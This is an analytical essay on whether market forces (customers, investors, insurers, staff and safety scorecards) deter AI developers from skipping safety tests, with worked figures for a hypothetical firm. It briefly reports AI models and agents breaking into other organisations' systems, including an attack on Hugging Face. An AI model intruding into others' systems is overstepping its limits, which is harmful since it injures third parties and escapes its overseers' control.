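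A year later, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, was still urging Congress to act. When the eight states sued in October 2026, Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said they were "not going to hold our breath" for a federal law. SB 53 would not apply where such a law overrides it. California also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved.

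## Whether customers, investors, insurers and staff punish AI developers

A $1 million fine barely changes Firm A's calculation, so most of the deterrence under the American state laws still has to come from the market. In 2026, developers weakened their promises to pause and their models broke into other organisations' systems, which gave customers, investors, insurers and staff ample reason to react.

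### Customers

Anthropic's sales show no obvious punishment by customers. In February the company dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and in July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion implies that sales more than doubled in the quarter after it dropped the pledge, from about $4.7 billion to $11.5 billion.

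OpenAI grew too. In October, three months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a source told Reuters that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had reached $50 billion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told investors that growth accelerated after it launched Astra.

But a company can lose a lot of revenue and still grow fast. Suppose Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 60 percent in the third quarter if it had never disclosed the break-ins. The incidents would then have cost it about $1.5 billion in three months, even though revenue still grew by 47 percent. Nobody can observe what growth would otherwise have been, and other factors strongly affected revenue. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower third quarter mainly to models that users liked less and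 to competition from Astra. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models. And since both companies had serious incidents that summer, customers who cared about safety had little reason to switch between them.

A dispute in February gives better evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions. The American government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

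Many consumers sided with Anthropic. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, while downloads of Claude rose by about half. This shows that some users will switch over a developer's stated limits when the dispute is widely reported and a comparable product is free to download. It is weaker evidence about business customers, who have to rebuild software and renegotiate contracts before they can leave. The one-day rise in uninstalls was also from a low base, and OpenAI's revenue kept growing.

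The government was the customer that punished Anthropic for keeping its limits. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the government's designation of the company, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

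If an important customer wants the firm to break its code, that customer's business adds to the gain from a breach (G), though supporters of market pressure usually assume that customers want the code kept. If Firm A could earn another $200 million from a client who wanted the model at once and did not care about the outside test, G would rise from $300 million to $500 million.

Customers could also write a developer's safety framework into their contracts, which would give them a legal claim if the developer broke it. They have often obtained an indemnity instead, which is a promise that the supplier will cover certain losses. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity gives the supplier a reason to avoid harming its customers, but it does not protect a hospital that has no contract with the supplier. A customer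 with full cover also has less reason to ask how the supplier tests its models.

### Investors

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first developer of its kind to list on a stock exchange. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks. SpaceX's devoted 38 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and Anthropic's business.

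Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold them at $83, and they closed at about $97 on the first day. Some buyers may have paid less than they would have for a safer company, but the price alone can't show that. Valuations had fallen before the listing for reasons other than safety. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers lowered their estimates from as much as $2 trillion to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and lowered them again after technology shares fell.

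Some investors may even value a company less for being cautious. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount the stock for this reason.

Older share-price studies help explain why investors might react weakly to a missing safety test. The economist Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues studied American companies that regulators had caught misstating their accounts. They estimated that the companies lost more than 7.5 times as much market value from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. For environmental violations, Karpoff and other colleagues found losses about equal to the legal penalties, which left little sign of a separate reputational loss. This difference makes sense because people who trade with a company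 that lies about its accounts have reason to fear for their own money, whereas pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the polluter. Firm A's breach resembles the pollution cases because hackers' victims bear most of the risk.

Investors react when an AI failure threatens sales. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard contained a factual error. The error harmed almost nobody, but investors feared that Google was falling behind OpenAI and Microsoft. Investors can therefore punish a company for looking slow, which makes it more tempting to skip a three-week test.

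Shareholders can also try to change a company's policy by voting. In February 2024 about 37 percent of votes at Apple supported a union federation's proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Such proposals are usually advisory, but a large minority vote can embarrass managers who want to keep investors' support.

Anthropic's public shareholders have much less influence. Its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the company warned that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers. The same protection that lets careful managers resist impatient investors would also let careless managers ignore worried ones. The trust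 isn't a complete safeguard either, since on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Investors who can't win a vote can still refuse Anthropic more money. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could ignore them for a while. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC he hoped the company would one day have an investment-grade credit rating and borrow, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Lenders would then rely partly on credit ratings, which would reflect a broken safety promise only if it threatened repayment.

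### What a listing adds

American securities fraud law covers private companies, but it is much easier to use against listed ones. A private developer deals with a modest number of large investors, who can ask questions before they buy and must usually show that a false statement misled them. Shares in a listed company have a public price, and courts can presume that people who bought at that price relied on the company's public statements. This allows thousands of small shareholders to sue together. They can also use the fall in the share price to estimate their loss.

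The rules are strictest for a public offering. Buyers can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $70 because a statement in those documents was false, buyers would lose about $12.7 billion. Most such suits settle for a small part of the claimed loss, but even a settlement of 2 percent would be about $255 million, far more than the fine for one violation of SB 53.

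Safety problems and broken promises can lead to securities charges. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million over assurances about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first of two fatal crashes. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. The Facebook case is more relevant to safety frameworks, because a developer that has already skipped a required test risks similar charges if it tells investors only that it "may" fail to follow its procedures.

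Long risk warnings also protect the company. An investor who has read that AI might cause a catastrophe will struggle to claim surprise when a model behaves dangerously. The company can also defend vague assurances about safety as puffery, the defence that defeated the shareholders of Standard & Poor's parent. Securities law is therefore more useful for enforcing a precise promise like Firm A's, provided the promise matters to the value of the shares.

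A fall in the share price directly costs shareholders money rather than the company, but the people who decide on a launch may be large shareholders. Anthropic's founders together owned a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 1 percent fall would cost them about $1.5 billion on paper. It is not yet known whether a broken safety promise can cause such a fall, because Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November.

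### Insurers

An insurer has a direct reason to care about a developer's precautions, because it pays when they fail. It can charge careful firms less, make the firm bear the first part of any loss, or inspect the firm's procedures. It can also make a safety test a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the firm skipped it. Insurance can change behaviour in other industries. Tomei and colleagues report that when premiums for American commercial buildings rose, some owners replaced their roofs to get better terms.

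Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when an insurer's influence is strong enough to outweigh this effect, and answers in two steps.

The first step is to look for reasons firms would take too little care without insurance. A firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it could do, may be racing for market share, or may have overconfident founders. Trout finds all three problems among AI developers. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, because market pressure already gives firms some reason to take care when a faulty product would hurt its buyer.

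The second step is to ask whether insurers would control the risk. They may compete by charging too little, or ask only for paperwork. Some have encouraged clients to hide information that might be used against them in court. Trout concludes that the best arrangement for AI would be one specialised insurer covering a few large developers for catastrophic risks. Ideally the developers would own it together, much as nuclear companies own theirs, so that each would pay for the others' carelessness. An insurer owned by a single developer would not work, because the risk would stay with that developer. Trout does not expect such a shared insurer to appear without a law requiring developers to buy the cover. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

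Ordinary insurers have good reason to avoid catastrophic AI risk. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Anthropic told investors that every individual insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

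The insurance market for AI has so far developed mainly around smaller risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering companies for AI tools that perform worse than expected, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines cover for AI agents with an audit against its own standard. These products could make businesses that use AI more demanding customers, but they put less pressure on developers to prevent rare disasters. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure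 was much lower.

A limit of that size gives an insurer little influence over Firm A. Suppose again that the outside test would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion cyberattack from 2 percent to 1 percent. The test is then worth 1 percent of the policy limit to the insurer:

| Policy limit | Fall in expected claims if Firm A runs the test | Share of the $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $3 million | 1% |
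| $5 billion | $50 million | 17% |
| $30 billion | $300 million | 100% |

If the insurer passed on the whole saving, the lower premium would match what Firm A gains by skipping the test only on a $30 billion policy. Refusing cover would be a stronger threat, but only if the law or Firm A's customers prevented the firm from selling an uninsured model. Tomei and colleagues suggest that investors could supply more insurance capacity through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. For AI, the disaster would first have to be defined precisely enough to determine when investors lose their money.

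### Staff

Employees have leverage because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Google is the clearest case of a company changing course. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

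Staff at OpenAI forced a faster reversal in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to its investors, so staff overruled a body that existed partly to restrain the company. They also had money at stake, because a planned share sale depended on the company's survival. In May 2024, former employees won a smaller change that directly affects enforcement. After the press reported that OpenAI could cancel departing staff's shares if they criticised it, the company said it would not do so and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements.

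Resignations over safety have a less certain effect. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Three days after that, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The resignation may have hurried the announcement, but the plan probably began earlier, and the summer's incidents were reason enough for it. Anthropic also didn't promise to slow down alone, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that any slower pace has to apply to the whole industry.

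The listing could make staff more or less willing to act against the company. Employees who become rich can afford to resign on principle, while those with unsold shares lose money if they expose a scandal. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, but most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A whistleblower could therefore lose a lot of money by speaking out during that time.

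### Public scorecards

Published grades could help people who have no time to read safety frameworks. The best-known are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. The institute gathers public evidence and surveys companies, and a panel of experts then grades each company. The July edition assessed nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas.

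| Company | Overall grade | Score (4.3 is the highest grade) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause. Yet all four scored higher than they had a year earlier in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76 and Meta 1.06. The indicators changed between editions, so small differences mean little. A broad average is a poor way to punish one broken promise. If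 the six areas had equal weight, and so did the four indicators in the framework area, losing two full grades on one of those indicators would lower a company's score by only about 0.08 points.

The index also grades companies against the reviewers' standards, so a company can lose points without breaking any promise. The trade publication eWeek presented the grades to business buyers as a question about their suppliers' governance, and cautioned that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use (*No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). Even if buyers followed the index, their choices would be hard to detect in sales figures, because the two companies with the best grades also make some of the most capable models.

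An article in ProMarket proposes a label more like a film rating. Developers would volunteer their models for independent evaluation and receive labels such as "child-safe", while state attorneys general would pursue false claims. Parents could use such a label more easily than an overall grade. But it would describe which users a product suits, so a model could be labelled "child-safe" even if its developer had skipped a test meant to stop hackers.

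### What Firm A could expect to lose

These findings suggest that Firm A's expected market loss is smaller than the treasurers' argument requires. Without compulsory disclosure, news of the missing test would probably reach the market only through an employee, an assessor or the organisation that should have run the test. A 10 to 30 percent chance of that happening seems reasonable, though this figure is a judgement.

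The size of the reaction is even less certain. At the low end, Firm A might lose 20 percent of its profit for a single quarter, or $50 million. At the high end, it might lose 20 percent for a year, or $182 million, and enough researchers might resign to delay its next model by a week. If a week is worth $100 million, as in the present launch, L is $282 million. L should not also include a fall in Firm A's share price, because that would mostly be investors' estimate of the same lost profits.

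| | L = $50 million | L = $282 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of discovery | $5 million | $28 million |
| 30% chance of discovery | $15 million | $85 million |
| Certain discovery | $50 million | $282 million |

Every figure is below the $300 million gain, but the last is so close that a $20 million settlement with shareholders, or a slightly longer reaction from customers, would deter Firm A. Accurate disclosure therefore makes little difference unless customers react strongly.

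Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth for business customers. In the disputes of 2026, they usually had to choose between a critic's reading of a framework and the developer's. They might react more strongly to a formal finding that a developer had broken a clear promise, especially if a company that had kept its promise offered a comparable model.
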